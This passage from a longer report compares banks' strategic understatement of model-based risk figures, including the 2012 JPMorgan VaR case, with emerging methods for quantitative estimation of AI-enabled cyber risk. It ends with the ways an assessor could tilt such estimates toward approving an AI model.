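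However, banks may have adjusted more slowly than this assumes. In *An Evaluation of Bank VaR Measures for Market Risk*, O'Brien and Szerszen (2014) studied daily figures that five large US banks had given the Federal Reserve. At two of the banks, VaR rose very slowly throughout the crisis, even as large losses continued. Most of the five used historical simulation, which calculates what a bank's current positions would have gained or lost on each day of a past period. These periods averaged about three years, so they included hundreds of calm days along with the new, volatile ones. VaR calculated this way could stay too low well into 2008 or 2009, and leaving out 2007 would not remove the problem.

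When Begley and his co-authors left out the crisis, from the third quarter of 2007 to the end of 2009, the link in their main comparison was no longer distinguishable from zero. Banks may bend their figures only when capital is very scarce, or the banks with the worst models may have happened to lose the most. The incentive explanation fits more of the evidence, particularly the stronger effect at banks with large trading operations, but exception counts alone can't show which explanation is right.

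### Choices inside the model

A second approach is to look at how banks built their models. In *Strategic Risk-Modelling by Banks*, Mariathasan, Merrouche and Sizova followed 17 large banks from 2002 to 2019 and recorded three modelling choices that regulators left to the banks.

Monte Carlo simulation, the main alternative to historical simulation, uses a computer to generate many random market movements from estimated volatilities and correlations. Banks that used it reported VaR at least 10% higher and had fewer exceptions. The capital rules require a ten-day figure, and banks that scaled up a one-day figure to get it reported at least 13% more risk than banks that modelled ten days directly. Banks that used more than the required year of data reported VaR about 50% higher.

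The 50% estimate is less reliable than the rest. Only one bank in the sample ever changed the length of its data history, so the estimate comes from comparing different banks, which may differ in other ways. Banks with longer histories also had 38% more exceptions over the whole period, mainly because of 2008 and 2009, when the additional data came from the calm years before the crisis. Although using a longer history is more cautious after a quiet year, it can understate risk during a crisis.

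Banks with low equity were on average about 30% less likely to choose the options associated with higher VaR. Choosing the looser options carried little risk of a penalty, because they rarely produced enough exceptions outside severe crises. A later version of the study, *Strategic Risk Modelling by Banks* (2026), adds that banks using the softer simulation method had more actual market risk but reported less of it.

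The banks also disclosed 252 larger model changes that needed a supervisor's approval, and roughly 60% of the new models lowered capital requirements. Low-equity banks were less likely than others to move to a stricter model, but no more likely to move to a looser one. Mariathasan and colleagues take this as a sign that supervisors restrained weak banks. This interpretation assumes that weak banks applied for looser models more often, which the researchers could not observe. They also found that low- and high-equity banks chose more similar models in countries with more supervisors per bank.

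Revising the rules did not necessarily fix the problem. *Banks' Next Top Model* (Sizova, 2021) found that US banks reported lower risk and had more exceptions after the United States changed its market-risk rules in 2013 to capture risk better.

### Two estimates of the same borrower

Loans offer a cleaner test than trading, because two banks often lend to the same company. Under Basel II, large banks could use their own estimates of each borrower's probability of default to set the capital they held against a loan. A company's probability of defaulting within a year doesn't depend on which bank estimates it, so two honest and equally skilled banks should produce similar estimates.

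*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) studies Germany's gradual introduction of this system from 2007. Supervisors approved the models one loan portfolio at a time, so for several years a large bank made the same kind of default estimate for all these loans, but only some of the estimates affected how much capital it needed. The same company might borrow from one bank whose estimate for the loan affected its capital and from another whose estimate did not.

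Banks' default estimates for the same company in the same year were 22–29% lower when the estimates determined their capital requirements. If a bank whose capital did not depend on the estimate put a company's chance of default at 0.38%, the median figure, a bank whose capital did would put it at about 0.27–0.30%. That lowers the capital requirement by some 12–18%, which is less than the drop in the estimate because the formula is not proportional. Yet the banks charged similar or higher interest rates on the loans with the lower estimates, and lost as much or more on them. They seem to have priced in a risk that their official estimates understated.

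This design avoids the objection that weakened the VaR study. A recession affects a company's chance of default whichever bank is lending, and comparing estimates within the same bank controls for differences in skill between banks. The gap was also wider where banks had more to gain from a lower estimate, for example when they were short of capital. Behn and colleagues calculated that using actual default rates instead of the estimates would have raised the required capital for the loans under the new system by €34.7 billion, or 76%.

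Banks do not appear to have marked down their old estimates, since the default estimate for an existing loan did not change significantly when the loan moved into the new system. But for loans made in the year after the reform, estimates fell short of actual default rates by about 0.8 percentage points more in 2009, and 1 point more in 2010, than for loans made in the year before it. Behn and his co-authors compare this to Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to influence it. For instance, loan officers might leave an unfavourable impression of a company's managers out of the model once including it would mean the bank had to hold more capital.

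American data support the same conclusion. In *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, Plosser and Santos (2014) examined the default estimates that fifteen banks gave regulators between 2010 and 2013 for large loans made jointly by several banks. They compared each bank's estimate with the median for the same loan in the same quarter. Banks with less capital gave lower estimates. The difference could reach a full percentage point, enough to change a typical loan's weight in the capital calculation by a third.

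Plosser and Santos compared each bank with itself over time and found that its risk estimates fell when its capital fell. The bias was larger for loans to private companies, about which outsiders know little, and for loans that made up more of the bank's portfolio. Low-capital banks' estimates also explained less of the variation in the interest rates they charged. These patterns fit a wish to save capital better than they fit the possibility that low-capital banks are less cautious and sincerely see less risk. However, some of the banks were still in a trial period in which the estimates did not yet determine their capital requirements.

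Disagreement between two banks does not prove that either is biased. *Banking on Disagreement*, by Jin, Kleymenova and colleagues, uses the same kind of data and links disagreement to differences in credit models and private information as well as to incentives. The earlier findings are persuasive because the low estimates come from the banks with the most to gain from them. Comparing estimates of the same risk from people with different stakes does not require any defaults, so it could also work for AI risk, where there are few outcomes to check estimates against.

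### Years in which banks overstated risk

Banks had very few VaR exceptions in calm years. This suggests that they did not always want the lowest possible VaR, which would have produced many more. *How Accurate are Value-at-Risk Models at Commercial Banks?* (Berkowitz and O'Brien, 2001) used confidential daily figures from six large US banks for January 1998 to March 2000. An accurate 99% VaR would have produced about five exceptions per bank, but only one of the six had more than three. At four of the banks, average VaR was from 1.6 to more than 3 times the loss it was supposed to estimate.

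Canadian banks were more cautious still. Perignon, Deng and Wang (2008), in *Do banks overstate their Value-at-Risk?*, expected 74 exceptions in 7,354 trading days at the country's six largest commercial banks but counted two. They estimated that the banks overstated their VaR by 19% to 79%.

Some of this caution was only apparent, because banks often counted fees and commissions in the daily trading profit they compared with VaR, although VaR covers only changes in the value of positions. For example, a bank with a VaR of $2.33 million that earns $0.5 million a day in fees could lose $2.6 million on its positions but record a loss of $2.1 million, which is below its VaR and so does not count as an exception. Frésard and Pérignon (2010) showed that this practice can let a faulty model pass its test.

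Some of the overstatement was real, though. Banks added up the VaR of different businesses without giving full credit for diversification, and were sometimes simply cautious. Manganelli (2001), an economist at the European Central Bank who commented on Berkowitz and O'Brien's paper, suggested another reason: supervisors punish a VaR that is too low but not one that is too high. A bank with capital to spare may gladly add a safety margin to its VaR to avoid trouble with its supervisor.

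The banks' caution did not protect them when markets turned. Nearly all the exceptions in Berkowitz and O'Brien's sample fell between August and October 1998, around Russia's default and the near-collapse of a large hedge fund, and some losses far exceeded VaR. A simple statistical model that used each bank's past profits and losses, but not its positions, tracked changes in volatility better than the banks' own models and required less capital on average. O'Brien and Szerszen found the same pattern a decade later, when VaR was about twice the appropriate level before the crisis and far too low during it.

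Slow models can explain that sequence, but not why two banks gave different risk estimates for the same borrower, or why the lower estimate tended to come from the bank with more to gain. The evidence suggests that banks used their discretion to report less risk when capital was scarce or when a lower estimate saved a lot of it. This evidence is good for loans and only moderate for VaR, and banks did not routinely understate their trading risk in normal years. None of these studies measures how much of the crisis losses came from deliberate understatement rather than from honest errors that all banks shared.

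### JPMorgan's new VaR model

Statistics can show bias in a bank's risk figures, but not the conversations behind it. In a 2012 case involving one JPMorgan Chase portfolio, investigators also had records of those conversations. The case explains none of the losses of 2007–2009, and it came after US supervisors had issued guidance on model validation in 2011. But it shows in detail how a risk figure can fall while the risk is rising.

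The main account is *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013), a report by staff of both parties on the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. The staff collected nearly 90,000 documents and reviewed more than 200 recorded calls and message exchanges. Several former employees in London declined to be interviewed, and the Senate had no power to compel them, so the report covers their side in less detail.

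The bank's Chief Investment Office managed about $350 billion of deposits that the bank had not lent out. Its London traders also ran a portfolio of credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies pay their debts. In late 2011 senior management told the office to reduce its risk-weighted assets, the total that determines how much capital a bank must hold. Carl Levin, the senator who chaired the investigation, described what happened next in a letter to regulators (Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, 2013). The traders estimated that selling enough of the portfolio would cost between $400 million and $516 million. The head of the office asked whether they could avoid a fire sale, and they decided to buy positions meant to offset the existing ones. Between January and March 2012 the portfolio's face value tripled, from about $51 billion to $157 billion.

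In January the growing positions pushed the office over its VaR limit, and the bank temporarily raised the limit. The office also pressed for approval of a new VaR model, which it had begun developing earlier because staff thought the old one overstated risk. The bank adopted the new model at the end of January, while the office was still over the limit. The new model halved the portfolio's VaR, which ended the breach without any sales. Halving the VaR of every position lets a desk hold twice as much under the same limit, but the bank did not lower the limit to match, and the traders kept buying.

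JPMorgan's own task force reported in January 2013 that the man who built the model had never built a VaR model before and had too little support. The bank's model reviewers, under pressure to finish quickly, required only limited backtesting and did not question closely enough why the new results were so much lower than the old ones. The model ran on a series of spreadsheets, and staff copied data from one to the next by hand.

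One of the spreadsheets contained a mistake. To measure how much a rate had moved, it was supposed to divide the change by the average of the old and new rates. It divided by their sum instead, which is twice the average, so every movement looked half as large as it was. The task force thought this had probably lowered VaR but could not say by how much.

The error in the formula may well have been accidental. If it had doubled the VaR, it would have made the breach worse, and someone would surely have looked for the mistake. Instead, it gave the office the result it wanted, and the reviewers missed it. Because people check unwelcome results harder than welcome ones, an approval incentive can let errors through even if nobody makes them on purpose.

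Risk measures other than VaR also gave warnings. The Senate report found that the office breached its various risk limits more than 330 times from January to April 2012. At the end of February, another of the bank's models estimated that the office's portfolio could lose $6.3 billion over a year of severe market stress, more than three times the estimate seven weeks earlier. One of the office's senior risk managers called the result "garbage". The bank's head of quantitative research defended it, pointing out that the office had added $33 billion of credit derivatives in those weeks. Trading continued until the head of the office stopped it on 23 March.

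The portfolio lost at least $6.2 billion in 2012, and the risk manager later told the Senate that the warning had been accurate. That slightly overstates the model's accuracy. The model described a severe year in the markets, but the loss came when markets were fairly calm, so the close match is partly a coincidence. Still, the warning was right about the size of the danger at a time when the portfolio's VaR had just been cut in half.

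The bank concluded that the London traders had been overvaluing their positions to make losses look smaller, and in July it added $660 million to the losses it had reported for the first quarter. It had also given investors a misleading VaR. In April it reported the office's average VaR for the quarter as $67 million without mentioning that the model had changed. In May it went back to the old model, and the figure for the same quarter became $129 million.

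## How to build a quantitative risk estimate for an AI system

JPMorgan's risk staff had years of daily prices to work with. Nobody has a comparable record of the harm people do with AI, so anyone estimating it has to combine several smaller estimates: how many people would attempt a certain kind of attack, how often they would try, how likely each attempt would be to succeed, and how much damage each success would do.

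SaferAI, a research organisation that works on AI risk management, published a detailed procedure for building a quantitative risk estimate in December 2025. It has six steps: choose scenarios, break each one into factors, estimate the baseline, pick key risk indicators, ask experts to estimate the uplift from AI, and combine the answers by random sampling. Murray and colleagues designed the procedure to also cover biological weapons, manipulation and loss of control over AI systems, but so far they have tested it in depth only on cyberattacks, where AI already adds to the risk and damage is easy to express in dollars. They don't claim it works for diffuse harms such as job losses.

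### Scenarios and factors

A scenario combines an attacker, a target and a type of attack. SaferAI classified attackers on a five-level scale, from amateur hackers to the most capable states, developed by the research institute RAND. Combining these levels with lists of targets and attack types gave 560 possibilities, far too many to model one by one. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) kept nine in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, the first application of the method. They favoured attacks that had been common and dropped those that AI would hardly affect or that were unrealistic, such as amateurs sabotaging a power grid.

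Favouring common attacks leaves out new ones, such as an AI agent that attacks self-driving cars with a self-spreading program. Murray and colleagues accept this because they look only twelve months ahead and expect novel attacks to make up a small part of the risk in that time. That seems reasonable for tracking ordinary crime but is harder to defend for a release decision, because people may use an AI model for years, and a developer that publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) cannot take them back.

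The second step is to split each scenario into four factors:

expected annual damage = attackers × attempts per attacker per year × probability of success × damage per success

The first two factors are separate because AI can draw in new attackers and can also let existing ones work faster. The third is usually the most complicated, so SaferAI breaks it down further:

P(success) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

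Each p is the probability that attackers get through one step of the attack, given that they got through the steps before it. The steps come from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts what hackers do into 14 tactics, such as getting into a network or moving from one machine to the next. A tactic counts as a step only if failing at it would end the attack. If attackers can try two independent routes with success probabilities a and b, the probability that at least one works is 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b). For routes that work 30% and 40% of the time, this is 58%.

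How finely to divide an attack into steps is a matter of judgement. Narrow steps are easier to match with a test of one skill. But an expert asked whether a state's hackers would get into a network can draw on everything they know about past break-ins, including methods nobody has listed. They lose that advantage when asked whether one particular method would work. And if experts imagine different methods at each step, their combined answers may not describe any attack that could really happen.

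### The baseline

This section uses an invented example throughout to show how the factors combine. Suppose 100 criminal groups each attempt the same kind of attack ten times a year without help from AI. The attack has five steps, with success probabilities of 0.8, 0.6, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.4, which multiply to 0.048, so 48 of the 1,000 attempts succeed. Each success costs the victim $1 million, so the baseline loss is $48 million a year.

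For real baselines, SaferAI used incident reports, law-enforcement figures and data from security companies, mostly from the two or three years before attackers began using AI widely. An AI security specialist then reviewed each risk model. To test whether a reviewer would catch errors, the researchers gave one of them twelve probabilities, three of which they had falsified along with the reasons for them. He objected to all three. This result is encouraging, but it comes from only one reviewer and one set of estimates.

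The data are a bigger problem than the reviewing. Attackers publicise their successes and victims often keep quiet, so nobody knows how many attempts fail, and any estimate of the probability of success is partly a guess. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which reports on a workshop of 22 experts, warns that as AI becomes an ordinary part of hacking, it will be increasingly difficult to find out what attacks look like without it.

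### Indicators and uplift

The next step is to find something measurable about an AI model that bears on these factors. The most direct evidence would come from uplift studies, in which some people attempt a task with AI and others without it. But these are expensive, and they apply only to the AI model that was available at the time. SaferAI therefore used benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. It wanted tests that current AI models were still far from completing, that researchers trusted, that had fixed scoring, and whose tasks it could rank by difficulty. Of about two dozen cybersecurity benchmarks, it kept two:

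- Cybench has 40 hacking puzzles from competitions, and the time the fastest human team needed indicates how hard each one is.
- BountyBench has 40 real software flaws for which companies had offered rewards, and an AI model has to find, exploit or repair them.

Neither tests whether an AI model can trick people, although some of the scenarios depend on that. For those scenarios, the experts had to infer a model's skill at deception from its skill at hacking.

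Researchers use expert elicitation to connect the benchmark to the factors. They ask experts to suppose that a given task is the hardest an AI model can reliably solve, meaning more than nine times out of ten. The experts then estimate how likely a criminal group with full use of the model is to get through a given step. They do this for about five tasks of increasing difficulty, and the researchers interpolate between their answers. The researchers can then use a new AI model's benchmark score to estimate its risk without consulting the experts again.

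Each answer consists of a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess, and the expert's confidence that the true value lies between the two extremes. People tend to be less overconfident when they choose their own confidence level. The experts answer alone, discuss their reasons as a group, and then answer again. With ten factors and five tasks, one scenario takes 50 answers per expert in each round.

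In the invented example, suppose the experts' best guesses for a certain AI model are those in the third column:

| Factor | Baseline | With AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 100 | 130 | 1.30 |
| Attempts per attacker per year | 10 | 12 | 1.20 |
| Step 1 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 1.06 |
| Step 2 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 1.17 |
| Step 3 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 1.20 |
| Step 4 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 1.10 |
| Step 5 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 1.25 |
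| Probability of success (all five steps) | 0.048 | 0.098 | 2.05 |
| Damage per success | $1.0 million | $1.1 million | 1.10 |
| **Expected annual damage** | **$48 million** | **$168 million** | **3.51** |

The uplift is about $120 million a year. None of the eight inputs rises by more than 30%, but the increases multiply, so the expected damage is three and a half times as high.

The breakdown also indicates where defences would help most. Bringing the fifth step back to 0.4 would cut the expected damage by $34 million, compared with only $10 million for bringing the first step back to its baseline. This ranking holds even if the experts are badly wrong about the number of attackers or the damage per attack, because an error in either changes both reductions by the same proportion.

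### Combining the answers by random sampling

Multiplying best guesses, as in the table, gives the wrong average when the uncertainty is lopsided. SaferAI therefore uses Monte Carlo simulation, as some banks do for VaR. Each run draws a random value for every factor from the range an expert considers plausible and multiplies the values. The average over many runs is the expected damage, and the spread shows how uncertain the experts are.

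For quantities with no natural upper limit, such as the number of attackers, SaferAI uses a distribution called PERT. Its average depends on the lowest possible value a, the most likely value m and the highest possible value b:

average = (a + 4m + b) / 6

An estimate that reports only best guesses can be much too low. If the number of attackers in the example is most likely 130 but could be anywhere from 100 to 250, the average is 145. If the damage per success is most likely $1.1 million but could be anywhere from $0.6 million to $4 million, the average is $1.5 million. With everything else unchanged, and if the two vary independently, the expected annual damage is $256 million, compared with $168 million using only the best guesses.

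The factors may also move together. Easier attacks would presumably attract more attackers, but SaferAI's method does not model that link. Suppose two cases are equally likely. In the first, AI helps only a little, and 100 attackers succeed 5% of the time. In the second, AI helps a lot, and 160 attackers succeed 14.6% of the time. The average number of attackers and the average success rate are almost the same as in the table, but the expected damage is $187 million overall and $308 million if AI helps a lot. Banks made a similar mistake on a much larger scale when they treated mortgage defaults as nearly independent.

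SaferAI captures some of this by taking all the factors in any one draw from the same expert, so an expert who is pessimistic about everything produces some very high totals. Modelling every link would take far more work, because the example's eight inputs form 28 pairs and each pair might need its own estimate. Jackson and colleagues note that most current risk models assume independence, and that this is rarely justified, because an AI model that is good at one part of an attack tends to be good at others.

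The simulation is also limited because its spread shows how unsure experts are about the average year, not how bad a single year could be. This would matter more for rare disasters than for everyday crime. If an attack happens once in ten years and costs $10 billion, experts might agree exactly that the expected damage is $1 billion a year. The simulation would then show no spread, even though most years would bring no damage and a few would bring $10 billion. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their method probably understates such risks and recommend modelling extreme events separately.

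### What the method found for nine kinds of cyberattack

SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity specialists, and nine agreed to take part. They gave two rounds of estimates for a single scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies, with a discussion between rounds. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers had an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five invented security experts. The model also assessed the ransomware scenario, and its estimates of the total risk were much lower than the human experts'. One human specialist checked the model's figures for implausible values.

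The researchers then compared the baseline with two levels of AI. The first was the best that AI models could do in October 2025, when they solved about 55% of Cybench tasks and 12.5% of BountyBench tasks. The second was a hypothetical model that could solve every task in both. In seven of the nine scenarios, the expected damage was higher with the AI of October 2025 than without AI. Phishing by amateurs had the largest proportional increase, because AI can gather information about victims and write each of them a personal message. The estimates were considerably higher still at the hypothetical level. AI models have improved a good deal since October 2025, so the hypothetical level may now be the better guide.

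In the other two scenarios, espionage by states and ransomware attacks on large companies, the expected damage fell. The simulated experts thought the AI tools of the time might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. But they also tended to give narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline ranges. As the PERT example shows, removing a long upper tail lowers the average even if the best guess stays the same. The two declines may therefore partly reflect how the simulated experts answered. The increases in the other scenarios also call for some caution, because they mostly depend on estimates from the same simulated experts.

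Murray and colleagues found that AI did not consistently favor either low-skilled or high-skilled attackers. None of the four factors was the main cause of the increase in every case, and the number of attempts per attacker never was. The researchers also compared small and large targets to see whether AI would let attackers take on bigger victims. For ransomware, the number of attackers going after small companies rose while the number going after large ones barely changed. For critical infrastructure, more attackers turned to large facilities, but successful attacks increased more at small ones.

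Two assumptions make these results hard to apply to a particular release. The first is that defenders do not improve their defences in response, which the researchers justify by noting that attackers usually adopt new tools faster. The second is that attackers can use all of the AI model's capabilities, as if it had no safeguards. A developer could correct for this by estimating how many attackers would get past its safeguards. In the invented example, if only a quarter of them did, the uplift would fall from $120 million to about $30 million. But the developer would need evidence for that fraction, and it would have a strong interest in a low estimate.

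The researchers advise against basing decisions on the exact figures for now, but they consider the results useful for comparisons, such as deciding which defences to strengthen first. That seems right, because a ranking can still be correct when the errors in a dollar figure are too large to trust it. The nine scenarios also don't add up to the total risk from cyberattacks, because the researchers had to narrow each one to make it specific enough to estimate. Nobody could therefore compare their sum with a risk threshold for cyberattacks as a whole.

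### Networks that estimate whether an AI system has crossed a threshold

Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) start from a risk threshold. In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, they propose using a Bayesian network to estimate the probability that an AI system has crossed it. A Bayesian network is a diagram of uncertain quantities, with arrows showing which ones influence which others. Each quantity has a table of its probabilities given the quantities that influence it. SaferAI also combines its factors in a Bayesian network, but uses it to calculate damage in dollars.

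The main attraction is that a network shows how much a new piece of evidence should change the estimate. Suppose, as another invented case, there is a 30% chance that an AI system can write phishing messages as well as an expert. If it can, the probability that it has crossed the threshold is 60%, and if it can't, 10%. Overall that is 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 25%. Now the system passes a test that 90% of systems with this skill would pass, but also 20% of systems without it. Bayes' rule gives the new probability that the system has the skill:

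P(skill given pass) = (0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2) ≈ 66%

The probability that the system has crossed the threshold rises to about 43%. The network also works backwards. Learning, before any test, that the system had crossed the threshold would raise the probability that it had the skill from 30% to 72%.

Jackson and her co-authors illustrate the approach with phishing, which they divide into how convincing the messages are, how well attackers target them, how far attackers can automate the work, and how many attacks there are. Some of the evidence is fairly direct, such as an experiment in which 54% of people clicked on links in messages from a largely automated AI system, the same share as for messages by human experts, compared with 12% for ordinary phishing. An industry group's counts of phishing attacks are harder to use. They rose from about 275,000 in the second quarter of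 2020 to 1.13 million in the same quarter of 2025, but they don't show how much of the rise AI caused.

The tables become unmanageable in large networks. A quantity with three yes-or-no influences needs 8 probabilities, and one with ten needs 1,024. Standard networks also cannot contain loops, so they cannot directly represent attackers and defenders reacting to each other. This gap is serious because the failures of VaR before 2008 came partly from banks reacting to the risks they were measuring.

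### Wide coverage with rough bands

SaferAI chose depth over breadth, but Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) put breadth first in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*. They adapted methods from nuclear power and aerospace, and prefer "a mediocre answer to the right question" to an excellent answer to the wrong one. Assessors work through an AI system's capabilities, its knowledge, the tools and access it has, and the parts of society it could affect. For each, they consider what harm would become possible if that one alone reached the highest plausible level. They consider the harm the system could do by succeeding at something harmful as well as by failing at something useful, because ordinary tests mostly catch failures.

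For each scenario they find, assessors choose a likelihood band and a severity band, each roughly a factor of ten wide. Together, the two bands give a risk level from 0 to 9. A workbook then collects the levels in a report card, along with the evidence and assumptions behind them.

Rough bands avoid false precision but can hide a large uplift. If one band ran from $10 million to $100 million and the next from $100 million to $1 billion, the invented example would move up a band, from $48 million to $168 million. With a baseline of $20 million, the same three-and-a-half-fold increase would bring it to $70 million, still in the same band. Bands are therefore better for finding risks that deserve a closer look than for measuring how much risk one AI model adds.

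### Separating the people who imagine disasters from those who price them

Even careful assessors can estimate the risks only of scenarios that somebody has thought of. To address this, *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes making the invention of scenarios a permanent job, separate from estimating their risks. One team writes detailed accounts of possible catastrophes. Insurance underwriters, who estimate risks for a living, then assign each scenario a probability and a distribution of losses. Decision-makers receive a summary, and the process starts again.

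Underwriters would use a standard insurance formula, in which total losses over a period are the sum of the losses from each event:

X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t)

Here N(t) is the random number of events up to time t, and each Z is the random size of one loss. If an event happens once every 50 years on average and the average loss is $20 billion, the expected loss is $400 million a year.

The idea has a precedent in terrorism insurance. For a US government programme in 2024, insurers had to estimate their losses from a car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium over Atlanta. The instructions specified the street corner, time of day and wind direction, so insurers had to estimate only the losses. Carpenter and his co-authors also want a probability, which is harder to estimate than the losses for an event with no precedent.

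They argue that the two jobs should be independent, and that detailed stories can reduce exaggerated fears as well as complacency, since writing out every step can show how unlikely a disaster is. In their mathematical model, the process gives better estimates than relying on past events alone, under certain assumptions about costs. This result supports trying the process, but it doesn't show that underwriters would be accurate about AI. A similar arrangement might have helped UBS with its stress tests.

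### Forecasts by AI models

All these methods take a lot of expert time. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people and AI models predict events, has automated the whole task. Its *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduces a public dashboard launched in September 2026. Four leading AI models each estimate the probabilities of various disasters, and the dashboard shows the median. According to the institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), each week the models search the web, choose what to read and give short reasons for their answers.

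At launch, the four AI models' median estimate of the probability that AI would cause a catastrophe killing at least a tenth of humanity was 0.47% by the end of 2030 and 6% by the end of 2050. Their estimates for 2050 ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%, while a panel of human experts who considered a similar question a few months earlier put the figure at 2%. The models also estimated that if AI improved faster than they forecast, the probability of catastrophe by 2030 would be 1.42 times as high.

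One reason to take these figures seriously is that in July 2026 an AI model matched the best human forecasters on the institute's own benchmark. But success on questions that have since been resolved may not carry over to catastrophes that have never happened. A more basic problem for release decisions is that the forecasts cover the whole world. They combine the risk from every developer, government and attacker, so a company can't use them to work out how much risk its next AI model would add. They could still serve as a rough check. If a company's estimate implied that its own model carried more risk than the world total, or that its risk was negligible while the world total rose quickly, the company would have to explain why.

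A developer could combine these methods, using rough bands to find the most important risks, separate teams to invent scenarios, and a detailed breakdown for the few cases that could change the decision. Jackson and colleagues, some of whom developed several of the methods, favour using multiple risk models for this reason. They point out that two risk models can give different estimates of the total damage but the same answer about which safeguard would reduce it most. As with VaR in calm years, though, such agreement is less reassuring if the risk models share the same benchmarks and experts.

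### Why numbers, if they are this uncertain

AI developers rely heavily on adjectives, the usual alternative to uncertain numbers. Jackson and colleagues reviewed developers' thresholds for cyberattacks in January 2026 and found that Microsoft's depended on "meaningful" uplift, Amazon's on "material" uplift and Google's on "sufficient" uplift. Most of the frameworks they reviewed also lacked a clear baseline for measuring uplift. Some compared a new AI model with existing ones, so each new model could add a little to the danger and still pass.

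In the invented example, AI raises the third step's probability of success from 0.5 to 0.6. Two experts could argue about whether that increase is "meaningful" without discovering whether they disagree about the facts or only about the word. If they give numbers, they can find where they disagree. If one expert puts the fifth step's probability of success with AI at 0.8 instead of 0.5, the expected damage is $270 million instead of $168 million. Both can see that the whole difference comes from that step, and they can look for a test to settle it. Murray and colleagues give this as a reason for publishing detailed figures that they don't yet trust.

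One of SaferAI's risk models also predicts that once AI models can do every task in BountyBench, each criminal group will carry out many more ransomware attacks that both encrypt and steal a victim's data. This prediction can be tested, because the increase would be large enough for security companies to see in their own data. If AI models reach that level and the companies see no increase, something in the risk model is wrong. The result would need careful interpretation, because defences and AI models both keep changing.

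The strongest objection to numbers is Taleb's objection to VaR, that a precise figure makes people overconfident. Some experts at the workshop had a similar worry about very detailed risk models, in which weak guesses can look like measurements. Publishing the range and the reasons along with the figure helps, but may not be enough once a busy executive has seen "$168 million" on a slide. However, an executive who instead reads that an AI model provides "no meaningful uplift" may feel just as safe and has less to check.

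### Whether developers use such estimates

It is unclear whether any developer yet bases release decisions on such estimates. In their January 2026 review, Jackson and colleagues found a few numbers in developers' cyber thresholds but generally no probabilities. Magic set its threshold partly at a tenfold fall in the cost of certain attacks. xAI defined a catastrophe as more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, but set no matching threshold for what its AI models could contribute to a cyberattack. OpenAI's 2023 framework included a threshold of doubled productivity on key hacking tasks, but the company later dropped that threshold, and the reviewers could find no public explanation. Later in 2026, Jackson and colleagues still described developers' thresholds as largely qualitative or based on capabilities.

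Regulation is pushing developers towards risk estimates without fully specifying how to make them. The code of practice under the European Union's AI Act calls on developers of the most advanced AI models to estimate and model systemic risks with "state of the art" methods, but does not define those methods. A California law, SB 53, requires developers to assess catastrophic risks (those that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage), but also leaves most of the method to them.

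Anthropic's Risk Reports come closest to making quantitative risk estimates a regular part of a developer's work. But quantifying risk in a report does not commit a company to holding back an AI model when the estimated risk is high.

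## Where an AI risk estimate can be tilted toward approval

The $168 million estimate in the previous section's invented example depends on dozens of choices that the evidence does not settle. An assessor who wants the AI model approved can take the lower option each time and give a good reason for it, as some banks seem to have done when they built their VaR models. These are the main choices:

| Choice | Option that lowers the estimate | A good reason for it |
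|---|---|---|
| Scenarios | Leave out attacks that have never happened | There are no data on them |
| Baseline | Compare with AI models already on sale | Attackers could use those anyway |
| Benchmark | Use one that current AI models mostly fail | It is closer to real hacking |
| Experts | Ask people who dwell on what stops attacks | They have practical experience |
| Safeguards | Count the share of harmful requests blocked | The developer can measure it |
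| Reported figure | Give the best guess | One extreme answer cannot distort it |
| Stopping point | Stop revising once the estimate is acceptable | Every review has to end |

### How small cuts multiply

If an assessor lowers each of the four factors (attackers, attempts, probability of success and damage) by 30%, the estimate falls to about $40 million, which is 24% (0.7⁴) of the original. This is below the $48 million baseline without AI, so the AI model would appear to reduce risk.

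Cuts that large are easy to spot. They put the number of attackers at 91, when there were 100 without AI, and somebody would ask why. Cuts of 10% are less conspicuous. The attackers fall from 130 to 117, the attempts from 12 to 10.8, the chance of success from 9.8% to 8.8%, and the damage per success from $1.1 million to just under $1 million. Expected damage drops by about a third, to $111 million. But the uplift drops by almost half, from $120 million to $63 million, because the baseline has not changed. If the assessor takes 10% off all eight inputs, treating the five attack steps separately, only $25 million of uplift remains. (Three of the eight would then be slightly below their baselines, which a careful reviewer might question.)

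Lowering the baseline as well makes the tilt harder to notice. If the assessor cuts all four factors by 30%, both with and without AI, the AI model still multiplies the damage by 3.5, but the estimated uplift is only $29 million.

### Which harms count, and compared with what

SaferAI had sensible rules for cutting 560 possible scenarios to nine, but similar rules could lower a developer's total. One rule, meant to save effort, was to remove scenarios that closely resembled others. If two similar scenarios each add $50 million and an assessor models only one, the total omits half of that harm unless the assessor counts both groups of attackers. One of the nine scenarios covers criminals who steal passwords and sell them. Buyers can use the passwords in many ways, but Murray and colleagues counted later damage only from ransomware. They disclose this and do not add the scenarios together,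 but a developer that did add them would get a total that was too low.

Experts at the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe thought that many current methods produce lower bounds on risk, because they cover only part of the possible harm. Nobody has an objective rule for how many scenarios are enough. A lower bound that is already above the risk threshold can justify holding a system back, but one below it cannot justify a release, because the omitted scenarios might add enough risk to cross the threshold. Organisations may leave out scenarios unintentionally, since most do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems, according to Ziosi and colleagues.

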